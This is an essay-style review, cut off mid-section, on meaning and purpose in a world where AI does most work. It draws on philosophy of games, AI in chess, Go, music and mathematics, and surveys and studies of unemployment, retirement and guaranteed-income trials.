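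### Games, artificial purposes and discovery

People who want their effort to be necessary can make it so by adopting rules. Bernard Suits built a theory of utopia on this idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue whose hero is the insect from Aesop's fable that would not store food for winter. Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules against the more efficient method of carrying it there because those rules make golf possible. A car can cover 42 kilometres much faster than a runner, but the rules of a marathon require people to run the distance, so a machine can make their effort unnecessary only if they allow it.

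Suits then imagined a world in which machines supply every material need, psychology has cured every personal trouble and scientists have nothing left to discover. Someone in this world could still build a house by hand. But since he could get one by wishing for it, he would be choosing an inefficient method for the sake of the activity, which makes carpentry a game. Suits concluded that only games would remain worth doing, and that they are therefore the ideal of human existence. Danaher reaches a similar conclusion. He considers merging people with machines, but prefers a "virtual utopia" in which people pursue their projects in worlds that technology sustains.

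Suits has his own hero, the Grasshopper, raise the most damaging objection. Near the end, the Grasshopper has a vision of people who discover that their carpentry and research had been games all along, and who decide that their lives were worthless. They had wanted to house people and find things out, and a game that resembles doing so is no use to them. Suits never fully answers this objection. Games can preserve skill and effort, but people who wanted to be needed by others have to replace that aim with another.

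The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the thought experiment further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he imagines a "solved world" with technology close to its physical limits. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people lose their jobs and turn to leisure, from deep redundancy, in which the practical reasons for much of their leisure disappear too. People would have no need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a device could put the knowledge into their brains. He thinks a good deal would survive, including pleasure, rich experience and activities people enjoy for their own sake. Some purposes would survive too. If a man wants his sister to sing at his wedding, a machine can't grant his wish by singing better than she does. People could also create purposes by making pacts or setting challenges.

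The wedding example is more convincing than the self-imposed challenges. A person who invents a goal because she has none knows why she invented it and loses nothing by dropping it, so she may give up when the effort becomes unpleasant. Advanced technology could change her brain to make her care intensely about the goal, but it could just as easily make her care about counting blades of grass. This suggests that people want more than a strong feeling of purpose.

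Bostrom's solved world is also a limiting case. The economist Tyler Cowen treats strong AI as a continuum with no single point of arrival. His *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026) opens with the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time. For a long time, people may live with machines that surpass them at some activities but not others.

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a 2025 guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks what meaning life would have if AI did everything better than people do. He uses the history of polar exploration to illustrate a loss that games do not make up for. Roald Amundsen's party reached the South Pole in December 1911, about five weeks before Robert Falcon Scott's, and nobody since could be first. People still ski to the Pole, and the journey is still hard, but they are no longer discovering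 anything. If machines make the important discoveries, scientists and philosophers could end up in the same position.

Being first matters greatly to researchers, but very few people have ever discovered anything. A bus driver or a grandmother can lead a meaningful life without being first at anything, so the worry that machines will make discoveries before us may apply mainly to researchers. Even in scholarship, a student who comes to understand a two-thousand-year-old proof gains something real, though many people have understood it before her. The worry applies more widely only if it is about being needed, which the driver and the grandmother may care about as much as any scientist.

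### Fields where machines already lead

Chess is the longest-running test. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about a decade no human player could beat the best programs. People kept playing, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, helped by the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. That figure counts accounts, many of them inactive, but it suggests that an activity can keep its point even when machines do it better.

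In *Why Does Anyone Do Anything?*, Cheadle argues that people kept chess a game between two humans, so machines have not ruined it. Stafford goes further in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, suggesting that meaningful activities will stay meaningful whatever machines can do, since people still gather at tournaments and pay for live music.

Cheadle's explanation is good, but it also shows why Stafford's inference goes too far. Most chess players were never paid and nobody relied on their moves, so machines had no useful work to take over from them. The few who make a living from chess do so largely because audiences and sponsors want to see humans compete. Hospital patients reading a leaflet, by contrast, don't usually care who translated it. Chess is therefore good evidence that hobbies can survive, but only weakly indicates how most workers would feel if they were no longer useful.

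Machines can improve how people play Go and still spoil the game for a particular player. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves barely changed for decades, then rose markedly after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, by four games to one in March 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and copying the machine's openings did not fully explain the improvement.

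Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He said that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He had also been in a long dispute with South Korea's Go association, so AI may not have been the only reason. Shin Jin-seo, who was a schoolboy when AlphaGo won, has studied intensively with AI and become the world's leading player. Two careers are limited evidence, but they fit Scripter's point that people build sources of meaning over years. Lee had spent his youth trying to become the best player there was, while players who grew up with AlphaGo could only hope to be the best human.

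AI-generated music makes up a much smaller share of listening than of uploads. The streaming service Deezer said in its October 2026 announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for 1% to 3% of listening, and in 2025 up to 85% of that listening was fraudulent.

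The difference between the two shares is weak evidence that listeners prefer human musicians, because the shares measure different things. New uploads compete for listeners with decades of existing recordings, so most new songs by humans also get very few plays. Deezer also labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, which must reduce their audience. The figures also cover only listeners, and the effects on musicians may differ. A guitarist who plays in her kitchen may not care what Deezer's subscribers stream, while a composer of advertising jingles could lose her income even if fans remain loyal to their favourite singers.

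Mathematics is closer to an ordinary job, because other people want the results and universities pay for the work. It also changed abruptly in 2026. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics since 1859. In a blog post of 25 November 2026, after a run of AI results in theoretical computer science, Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", and that he had never felt this before. (P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.) Researchers who mainly want to know the answers have reason to be pleased, but a graduate student who had hoped to find that proof might be disappointed.

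In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston recalled how other mathematicians reacted when he solved their field's problems too quickly. In the 1970s he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the area, and some were advising students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He came to think that his colleagues had wanted understanding more than a stock of theorems, and in his later work he put more effort into building the background others needed to join in.

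Thurston's remedy might also work with machines, if AI systems produced explanations that people could learn from and build on. But the mathematicians who left foliations moved to other problems where their efforts still mattered. If machines were ahead of people in every branch of mathematics, there would be no such problems to move to, and mathematicians would have to value understanding enough to pursue it with no hope of being first.

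## Surveys of what people want from work and would do without it

Most of the arguments so far depend on guesses about what workers value, which surveys can help check. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The polling organisation More in Common ran the survey. The Indian respondents came from online panels and 77% had a degree, so their answers are weak evidence about most Indian workers.

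Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs is affiliated with both the company and the University of Oxford. An AI company has an interest in how people think about automation, and it could influence which questions researchers ask as well as how they report the results. Jacobs's main conclusion, that replacing people's incomes may not make up for losing their jobs, is not obviously convenient for such a company. Chan and colleagues reached much the same conclusion, but they also work at Google DeepMind and Jacobs thanks Chan for feedback, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

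### Four reasons for having a job

Jacobs asked workers how important nine things were to their working lives, on a four-point scale, and averaged eight of the answers into four scores:

- **Transactional:** pay, and benefits such as healthcare and a pension.
- **Intrinsic:** a sense of purpose, learning new skills, and contributing to society.
- **Community:** belonging at work, and chances to meet people.
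- **Status:** social status or recognition from others.

Jacobs assigned each worker the profile on which they scored highest. He left out people without jobs, workers who scored the same on all four profiles and those who rated nothing as important enough to qualify. Of the remaining 6,224 workers, 33% were intrinsic, 26% transactional, 23% community-oriented and 17% status-driven.

The quarter of workers classed as transactional leaves out others who rated pay and benefits as highly as anything else. Almost a third of those classified had two or three scores tied for highest, and Jacobs gave them whichever of the tied profiles had fewer workers scoring that high. Top marks were most common for pay and benefits, so workers with a tie at the top of the scale were never classed as transactional. For example, a nurse who rated her pay, her benefits and all three intrinsic items "very important"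 would count as intrinsic. Jacobs found that comparisons between the profiles gave similar results without this rule, but the rule still affects the profiles' sizes.

The list also leaves out providing for a family. Tomasi's janitor, who is proud that his household lives on what he earns, would probably rate pay as very important and count as transactional. Some workers who seem to care only about money may therefore have the pride that Tomasi thinks a basic income would undermine.

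The profiles hardly varied with income. The intrinsic share was 32% among low-income workers and 34% among high-income workers. By occupation, it was 33% in skilled trades and 38% among professionals. This is evidence that people other than well-paid professionals also look for purpose in their jobs.

Countries differed more, with a transactional share of 38% in the United States, 32% in Britain, 19% in Denmark and 15% in India. Jacobs points out that America has a weak safety net and Denmark a generous one. If people care less about pay once they feel secure, a guaranteed income might change what they want from a job. But four countries are too few to establish this, and India's low figure may reflect its unusual sample.

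### What it would take to make people quit

Jacobs next asked workers to imagine receiving a guaranteed income if they left their job, with their benefits preserved. The first offer was 60% of their current salary, and it rose by ten percentage points after each refusal, up to 120%. For example, a bus driver earning £30,000 who refused £18,000 and £21,000 but accepted £24,000 would have a threshold of 80%.

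A slight majority accepted 80% of their salary or less, about 65% accepted 90% or less, and about three-quarters accepted their full salary or less. Few others accepted the higher offers, and 20% refused even 120%.

Jacobs's model of the choice can be written as follows, with everything converted into money:

income demanded = pay + (value of the job's other benefits − value of what the person would have outside it)

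Suppose the bus driver values the company and usefulness of his job at £4,000 a year, and extra time with his family and on his allotment at £10,000. He would then ask for 30,000 + 4,000 − 10,000 = £24,000. In this model, anyone who accepts less than full pay, as most of Jacobs's workers did, expects to be better off outside the job, money aside. These workers may value purpose and company at work and still expect to find as much elsewhere, which is roughly Danaher's position. They may also have wanted to escape parts of the job they disliked that are not listed separately in the model, such as commuting or a bad manager.

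These answers do not predict how many people would quit under a basic income. Jacobs calls the payment a basic income, but people would get it only if they left their jobs, whereas a true basic income would come on top of their wages. The offer was also hypothetical, and Jacobs warns that people may exaggerate their attachment to a job when they give up no real money by refusing. They could also exaggerate their readiness to leave, since Chan and colleagues report that the vast majority of lottery winners keep working.

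Differences between the profiles were small:

| Profile | Refused even 120% of pay | Would volunteer or care for family | Would do paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Community | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status | 17% | 45% | 55% |
| Transactional | 14% | 46% | 39% |

Among people who accepted an offer, intrinsic workers asked for 1.85 percentage points more of their salary than transactional workers with similar incomes, occupations and backgrounds. That is $1,110 a year for someone earning $60,000. This comparison leaves out people who refused every offer, who are the most attached to their jobs. When Jacobs included them, the gap grew to about 4.6 to 5.8 points under the main assumptions about what they would have accepted. Even so, a worker's profile is a weak predictor of their answer. The profiles, perceived AI threat and all the background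 variables together explained about 5% of the variation among those who accepted.

Starting the offers at 60% also makes some differences impossible to see. At least half of the status-driven workers who accepted any offer took the first one, and some of them might have accepted less.

Refusal rates were 21% among low earners, 18% among middle earners and 22% among high earners. Expected pay rises may explain some refusals but probably not all of them. Workers under 30 have the most years of possible pay rises ahead, yet among people who accepted an offer, they had the lowest average threshold, at 73% of salary, compared with 78% for those aged 55 and over.

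Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them asked for less, whatever their profile. They may have been comparing the offer with a job they did not expect to keep. But Jacobs cannot rule out that pessimistic people both fear automation more and settle for less.

### What people say they would do instead

Jacobs also asked people how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income. Respondents could choose several of nine activities. Among transactional workers, 79% chose at least one form of leisure or travel, and 11% said they would look for another full-time job.

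Jacobs describes this as functional retirement, which is too strong. Many of the same people must also have chosen other activities, since 46% of transactional workers picked volunteering or care and 39% picked paid work or a business. Someone who ticks "travel" may mean a two-week holiday. The question measures which activities appeal to people, and only time diaries can show how many hours they give to each.

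Status-driven workers asked for the least money to quit and were the most likely to plan on more paid work. Jacobs suggests that they accepted low offers because a guaranteed income would let them look for a better job or start a company. They could do that in a society where work was optional, but not in one where machines did every job, so their plans are the most vulnerable to full automation.

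Intrinsic workers' plans look easier to carry out without a labour market, because most of these workers mentioned volunteering or care. International data offer some indirect evidence on whether those activities would give them enough purpose.

### Income, religion and purpose

Stevenson finds that life satisfaction rises with national income but sense of purpose does not. A country's average income also has little relationship with answers to less abstract questions about whether people felt proud of something they did yesterday, felt bored, or did something interesting. Life satisfaction also rises with income within each of the 25 largest countries, and Stevenson finds no clear level at which it stops rising.

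Oishi and Diener's finding about religiosity suggests that people in poor countries may report a purpose more often because religion gives them one that does not depend on what they earn or own. If so, religion already gives many people a purpose outside the labour market.

The comparison does not prove that religion is responsible, because religious countries also differ from secular ones in family size, community life and much else. People who have learned to think of life as having a purpose may also be more willing to answer yes. A government could not easily use the finding, since people are unlikely to adopt a faith because their jobs have disappeared.

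Stevenson concludes more broadly that earning more may reduce people's sense of purpose if it leaves them less time for friends, volunteering or worship. Shorter working hours could then help, but only if people spent the extra time on those things. Americans' average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, mostly before the pandemic.

### Are the most satisfying jobs at risk?

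Losing a job matters more to someone who found it rewarding. The comparison of jobs and automation in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* covers 417 occupations. For each one, the researchers averaged two percentages from a Payscale survey of 2.7 million people: the share who were satisfied with their job, and the share who thought their work made the world a better place. They then fitted a straight line to predict this average from exposure to automation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

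- With the 2013 exposure estimates: 69.9 − 16.6 × exposure
- With the 2023 exposure estimates: 59.7 + 4.6 × exposure

On the first line, the predicted average falls from about 70% in an occupation with no exposure to 53% in one with full exposure. On the second line, it rises from about 60% to 64%. Exposure explains 27% of the variation between occupations for the first line and 1% for the second.

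Both lines use the same Payscale answers, which date from 2013 to 2015, so the change comes entirely from the exposure estimates and not from workers' feelings about their jobs. The 2013 figures are estimates of the probability that computers could take over an occupation. The 2023 figures are the share of an occupation's tasks that language models, with suitable software, could help someone finish in half the time or less. The analysis is therefore good evidence that AI could now speed up work in satisfying occupations, but not that it will eliminate them.

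Jobs also combine good and bad tasks, so averages for whole occupations can be misleading. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI, as measured from patents, more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and less exposed tasks more with personal relationships and emotional awareness. If AI takes the exposed tasks, people who value their job for its relationships may lose less than those who value it for creative satisfaction. But the study included only tasks done mainly on a computer, which leaves out much of the tiring physical work that people might be happy to hand over.

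### Polls on jobs, purpose and dignity

Many people think others need jobs, regardless of what they would do themselves. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which robots and AI did almost all paid work. Chan and colleagues report that 67% said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that fewer than 30% of people in every age and voting group welcomed being free to pursue their interests instead.

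This seems to conflict with Jacobs's finding that most workers would leave their job in exchange for their current salary or less, but the questions differ. Blue Rose asked what people in general need when almost nobody has a job, while Jacobs asked what one person would accept while everyone else kept theirs. Someone could happily retire early and still worry about a town where all the young men lacked purpose. The Blue Rose question also combines purpose with dignity, so a respondent who thought jobless people could find plenty of purpose might still have agreed because society looks down on them.

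People asked to choose between guaranteed jobs and guaranteed income tend to prefer jobs. Blue Rose found this in the United States, although consistent Democratic voters leaned towards a basic income. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people in 60 countries, conducted by two nonprofits, the Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project. In it, 52% preferred a world of guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred one of guaranteed income. The survey averaged fewer than 20 respondents per country, so it provides little evidence about opinion in any one country.

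People may prefer guaranteed jobs because they doubt that income payments would last, rather than because they love work. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the survey, suggested that people trust their ability to get ahead through work more than they trust an AI economy to provide a stable income.

Making people choose between the two policies also hides how many would support both. In 2017 Pew Research Center asked 4,135 American adults about each policy separately. Asked to imagine that machines could do many human jobs, 60% favoured a guaranteed income, and 58% supported paying people to do tasks that machines could do faster and more cheaply. The second result suggests that many Americans do not share Cordasco and Véliz's worry about protected jobs, though people could support such a scheme without taking pride in a job it provided.

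Wording can influence answers as well. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticises a later Blue Rose survey that showed respondents a political advertisement claiming AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says the figure has no credible basis. The survey illustrates how easily a pollster can frighten people before measuring their views, but the criticism does not apply to the earlier poll on purpose and dignity.

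Most respondents have never lived as adults in a society without jobs, a more basic problem that careful wording cannot solve. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) describes nearly 1,000 voters' written answers about how people should earn a living and find purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. The most common theme was work that needs human connection, such as nursing, teaching and therapy. Many other voters recommended skilled trades, and one wrote, "AI will never turn a wrench." Some, mostly Democrats, wanted a basic income, but a large share of the answers were advice about which job to get next.

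That advice is reasonable for uneven job loss, the situation closest to what these voters know. It is much less informative about a society where nobody needs a job, because the voters live in a society organised around jobs. Susskind makes a similar argument about the unhappiness of the unemployed. The voters' grandchildren might answer differently.

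## Studies that follow people through job loss and retirement

Most of those voters were guessing about a life they had never lived. The best-known early account of people who did live it comes from Marienthal, a village of 1,486 inhabitants near Vienna (Oeser (1939), *The Marienthal investigation*). The village depended on one textile factory, which closed in 1929. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld wrote that all but eighty people were then without work (Lazarsfeld (1932), *An unemployed village*). *The Marienthal Study*, from the sociology archive AGSO in Graz, gives lower figures, with about half the workers unemployed and three-quarters of families affected. On either count, few studies have come closer to observing a whole community without jobs.

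### Marienthal after the factory closed

Lazarsfeld's team worked on the study from November 1931 to May 1932. He didn't want the villagers to see his psychologists as reporters, so each psychologist had to do something useful. They handed out winter clothes, taught sewing and gymnastics, and ran medical consultations. Keeping household accounts was unpopular, so the team eventually offered the popular sewing class only to women who promised to keep them. They also sat behind a window and timed people walking down the main street. By the end they had records on 478 families, 62 life histories, 80 time sheets and meal records for 40 families, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020).

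In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel called the unlimited free time of unemployed workers a "tragic gift", even though workers had fought hard for more leisure. Of 100 men, 88 wore no watch. On the main street, 46 of the 68 men they counted stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of the 32 women. Men who filled in time sheets could not account for their days. One 33-year-old recorded an hour for waking his sons, and for the late morning he wrote, "In the meantime midday comes around."

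The men did not use the time to read, either. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and recently added books. Between 1927 and 1931 the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local members and the gymnastics club lost half. Cost explains little of this decline, because clubs had cut their fees for unemployed members to almost nothing. The organisations that kept their members tended to offer a material benefit. The cremation society, which spared families a sudden funeral bill, grew by 19%.

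The decline was uneven. The theatre club put on four productions in 1929, when people thought they were about to starve, and ten in 1930. Women's days also stayed full, since they still had to cook, clean and mend clothes on very little money. Jahoda and colleagues described them as "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". This unpaid work gave them a timetable and a purpose, but many still wanted their factory jobs back, for the company as well as the wages, even though those jobs had meant doing the housework late into the night.

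Lazarsfeld later called parts of the method "very naive". The team never stated how it chose its samples, and it sorted families into types by intuition. Clavey (2019) places the study within Austrian Marxist debates about the prospects of the working class, so the researchers had political reasons to care whether unemployment made workers rebellious or apathetic. The library and membership records are the most reliable part, because other people had kept them since before the closure.

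A larger difficulty is that the village was desperately poor. Households lived on about a quarter of their former wages. Families that the team classed as "unbroken" had 34 schillings a month per adult-equivalent, the resigned had 30, those in despair 25 and the apathetic 19. A difference of five schillings could determine whether a child had shoes to wear to school. The men may have lost their sense of time because they had no job, or because they were hungry and had no money to do anything.

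### Lost routine or lost money

Jahoda thought that people need outside demands to keep them active, and that few can replace those demands when they lose their jobs. Fryer attributed most of the harm of unemployment to financial strain, and objected that Jahoda portrayed the unemployed as too passive. Sage (2017), in *Reversing the Negative Experience of Unemployment*, adds a third account, by the sociologist Douglas Ezzy, in which the harm comes from moving from a position society values to one it despises.

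Each theory implies a different remedy. A secure income would undo most of the harm if Fryer is right. If Jahoda is right, people would also need something that organises their days and connects them with other people. On Ezzy's account, neither would be enough while others still looked down on people without jobs.

Creed and Macintyre's *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits* (2001), the Australian survey in which financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing, covered only 248 people. Accounts of its weaker effects conflict. According to the paper's abstract, all five latent benefits contributed, whereas Chan and colleagues exclude social contact and regular activity.

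*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain the confusion. It pools much more data, from 106 studies conducted mostly in Australia, Europe and North America. The first two columns below show the gap in each benefit between employed people and others, in standard deviations. A gap of 0.94 means that the average employed person feels more valued than about 83% of unemployed people, if scores follow a bell curve. The last column shows how many standard deviations mental health improves when someone has one standard deviation more of that benefit and the same amount of the other five.

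| Benefit of a job | Gap with unemployed people | Gap with retired people | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | no clear gap | 0.20 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | no clear gap | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Regular activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Social contact and regular activity have such small independent effects that a survey of 248 people could easily miss them. Money has the largest effect, which counts against Jahoda's later belief that modern welfare states had made money a minor part of the problem. But the effects of purpose, time structure and status are nearly as large, so Fryer's account is incomplete too. All six factors together explain 19% of the differences in mental health between people.

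The table also suggests why retired people are mostly content. They have even less company than unemployed people and are also short of activity, but these two benefits have the weakest links to mental health, and retired people have kept their status and money. The exact figures are uncertain because the comparison includes few studies of retired people.

Paul and colleagues used data from a single point in time in each study, so it is unclear whether empty days cause depression or depressed people see their days as empty. Research by Zechmann and colleagues, as described by PsyPost, followed unemployed people into work, and its results fit Jahoda's theory. People who found jobs reported less distress and financial strain, and more social contact and shared purpose. The jobs may not have to be good ones, since even unskilled manual workers in a German sample of 998 people reported more of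 the latent benefits than people without jobs did (*The need for work*).

Other comparisons support Fryer. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Savings protected the Americans but not the Europeans, as one would expect if lack of money caused much of the harm in America. More generous unemployment benefits also weakened the link between unemployment and suicide across American states. But Sage cites research showing that unemployed people have lower wellbeing even in Europe's most generous welfare states.

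### Deaths after plant closures, and lasting scars

Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined 237 cross-sectional and 87 longitudinal studies in *Unemployment impairs mental health* (2009). Unemployed people were 0.51 standard deviations more distressed than employed people, and 34% of them had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed. Some of that gap must exist because people in poor mental health lose jobs more often. But Paul and Moser also found that unemployment harmed mental health in studies that followed people over time and in studies of factory closures, which largely avoid this problem.

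In Denmark, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79% more likely to die that year than similar workers who had not. After twenty years the excess had fallen to 11%. Chan and colleagues report that suicide, traffic accidents, alcohol-related disease and mental illness all contributed. If 20 in every 10,000 workers of a certain age would normally die in a year, a 79% increase means about 36. The risk of death remains low, but the effect is large for a country with such good benefits. Marinescu cites a study that also found higher mortality after job loss in the United States.

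Researchers disagree about how long the psychological harm lasts. Several studies found that people remained less satisfied with their lives after returning to work, an effect called scarring. An American study using updated methods then found no scarring, but when German researchers applied the same methods to Germany, they found that the harm lasted at least five years after people returned to work. The two countries may differ because losing a job probably has a more lasting effect where it is less common. *Employment affects psychological wellbeing*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, describes research that suggests another possible reason for lasting harm. Losing a job hurt people more than finding one helped them, perhaps because people who have been unemployed fear it will happen again.

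Scarring fits Scripter's argument that people cannot easily replace a source of meaning they have built over years. So does Sage's observation that skilled, qualified and conscientious people tend to suffer more from unemployment, although they usually have better prospects of another job. Neither finding confirms the argument, because people who return to work may have taken worse jobs, and skilled people also lose more pay.

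### Dissatisfied people having ordinary days

Andreas Knabe and colleagues found that unemployed Germans rate their lives much lower than employed Germans do, but that the two groups' average mood is about the same. When the researchers compared the groups during similar activities, the employed people felt better.

An example with invented figures shows how the averages can still match. An employed woman is awake for 16 hours. She rates her 8 hours at work 5 out of 10 and her 8 hours of free time 7, so her average is 6. Her unemployed brother worries, so he enjoys his free time less and rates it 6. But all 16 of his waking hours are free, so his average is also 6.

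When an unemployed man rates his life as a whole in a survey, he compares his situation with what he expected of himself and what people around him have, rather than adding up his hours, and he does badly in that comparison. If machines did most paid work, people's hours would probably change as his did, but the comparison would depend on what everyone else was doing.

Mood is therefore a more encouraging measure than satisfaction for Danaher's side of the argument. Neither measure covers deaths, and the Danish figures on deaths make it unlikely that unemployment only changes how people answer questionnaires.

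### People who leave work at the end of a career

Retired people also give up their jobs, but most do well. In large American surveys, more than 90% of them are satisfied with their lives. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which the psychologist Mo Wang followed people through retirement and found three paths. Wellbeing hardly changed for about 70%, dipped and then recovered for about 25%, and improved steadily for about 5%, often after they left stressful or unhappy circumstances. Wang found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently. However, the sample included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so it left out some of those who fared worst.

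The averages also combine people who chose to retire with people who had no choice. Between 20% and 30% of retired people say that ill health, a layoff or the need to care for someone forced them to retire. Their wellbeing is lower than that of people who chose to retire, even when researchers compare people with similar health and income, though these comparisons may miss health differences that surveys don't record. But choice seems to matter outside retirement too. Among American mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse adjusted than those who had a job but wanted to be at home.

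Even a chosen retirement may do some harm. A meta-analysis found that retired people had a slightly weaker sense of purpose, although people leaving physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often report a stronger one. Memory and other mental abilities may also suffer. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries that encourage people to retire at different ages, and found that people in their early sixties did worse on memory tests where more of them had already retired. This comparison would be weak on its own because countries also differ in schooling and much else, but later studies within the United States and Britain confirmed the result. Another study found a larger decline among men than women.

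The usual explanation is that people lose abilities they stop using. If so, learning Italian might protect a retired bookkeeper as well as continuing to do accounts would. The risk would then depend on what people do with their time, and a society without jobs could reduce it by helping them learn.

### Unemployed Germans who reached pension age

Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied unemployed Germans who retired when they became old enough to draw a pension, without taking another job first. Their incomes and daily routines barely changed, but their life satisfaction rose significantly. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when unemployed people passed the early retirement age in their country, although neither government payments nor social activity rose significantly.

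This is hard to explain on either Jahoda's or Fryer's account, because the new pensioners had no more time structure, company or money than before. But nobody expected them to have a job any more, and their improvement largely fits Ezzy's account. A man who feels like a failure for watching television all afternoon when he is unemployed at 64 can do the same a year later and enjoy it as part of a retirement he thinks he has earned.

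The change of label may not be the whole explanation. A pension is also more secure than unemployment benefit, and people who receive one no longer have to apply for jobs or attend appointments with officials. People can see these changes coming, and can feel relieved about a secure future even if their current income stays the same. Either way, some of the misery of unemployment comes from how society treats people without jobs, which a government could change without finding them work.

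Telling a 35-year-old that she has retired would probably not have the same effect. Older people feel entitled to rest because they have worked for decades and most of their friends are retiring too, and neither would be true of her.

### How much activity is enough

A society with little paid work left might be able to share it out. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) examined how much work each person would need for their wellbeing, using a British survey that questioned more than 70,000 people of working age repeatedly between 2009 and 2018. When people moved from unemployment or looking after a home into a job of up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average. Longer hours brought no clear further improvement. The results for life satisfaction were less consistent, and women showed no comparable gain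 until they worked about 20 hours a week.

On these figures, Keynes's fifteen-hour week would be more than enough to protect most people's mental health. But the hours themselves probably don't account for all of the benefit. Working eight hours leaves most of the week without structure, but it lets someone say she has a job. That might carry little prestige if everyone worked one day a week. People also chose these small jobs, often while a partner earned a full wage, and some may have taken one because they were already feeling better.

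Volunteering in later life can also help in small amounts. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which older people benefited from as little as one hour a week and gained little from doing more than two. Volunteers reported greater life satisfaction and a stronger sense of purpose, and had better physical and cognitive health. The benefits were larger when people did a variety of activities and felt appreciated.

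Healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer in the first place. Following the same people over several years reduces this bias but does not remove it, because someone whose health is about to fail may stop volunteering before a survey records the illness. The link with appreciation is still plausible, because appreciation would provide some of the status that people otherwise get from a job.

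Caring for others is a less dependable substitute. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health, while those who become a child's main carer often suffer from the strain. A retired woman who looks after her grandson on Thursdays can enjoy being needed and still have the rest of the week to herself, but if his parents disappear from his life, she has to look after him every day.

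### Living among people who work

Almost everyone in these studies had neighbours, relatives or a partner with a job. Researchers can partly measure how this affects the results. In Britain, unemployment did less psychological damage to people whose partner was also unemployed, or who lived in a region where many others of their sex were out of work. Across 29 studies, unemployment did more harm in countries where people felt more strongly that everyone ought to work. Both findings suggest that the shame of unemployment would fade if joblessness became normal.

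They are only small steps towards that situation, because even in a region with 20% unemployment, most adults who want a job have one. Living among others who are unemployed doesn't prevent every harm of job loss, either. In the Danish study, job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high, perhaps because people there had less chance of finding another job.

In the Austrian village of Marienthal, nearly everyone was out of work together. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that despair would have set in at a higher income if the villagers had been living among people with jobs. Shared misfortune may therefore have helped, though the men still drifted through their days. But the villagers were poor, they had grown up expecting to work, and the rest of Austria still judged people by their jobs. Nobody has studied a similar village where the factory closed but the wages continued.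 Almost ninety years after the study, Austria chose Marienthal for a trial of the opposite remedy, a guaranteed job.

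## Randomised trials that gave people work or money

A guaranteed job provides both a wage and something to do, so a trial of one cannot easily show whether unemployed people suffer mainly from lack of money, as Fryer thought, or from losing the other things a job provides. To separate the two, researchers have to give some people paid work and similar people the same money without the work. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that did this in Bangladesh with refugees from the Rohingya minority, who had fled mass killings in Myanmar in 2017.

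### Paid work against cash in a refugee camp

Rohingya refugees have no legal right to work in Bangladesh, and only 11% of the 745 participants had worked in the month before the study. On a standard questionnaire, 78% qualified as depressed. The researchers randomly assigned small blocks of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks. People in the control group received 50 taka ($0.60) a week for answering a short survey. People in the cash group received 450 taka ($5.30) a week for the same survey, enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume in a week.

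The third group earned about the same 450 taka by working three days a week. Four times a day they walked around their block and marked on illustrated sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day and required no reading.

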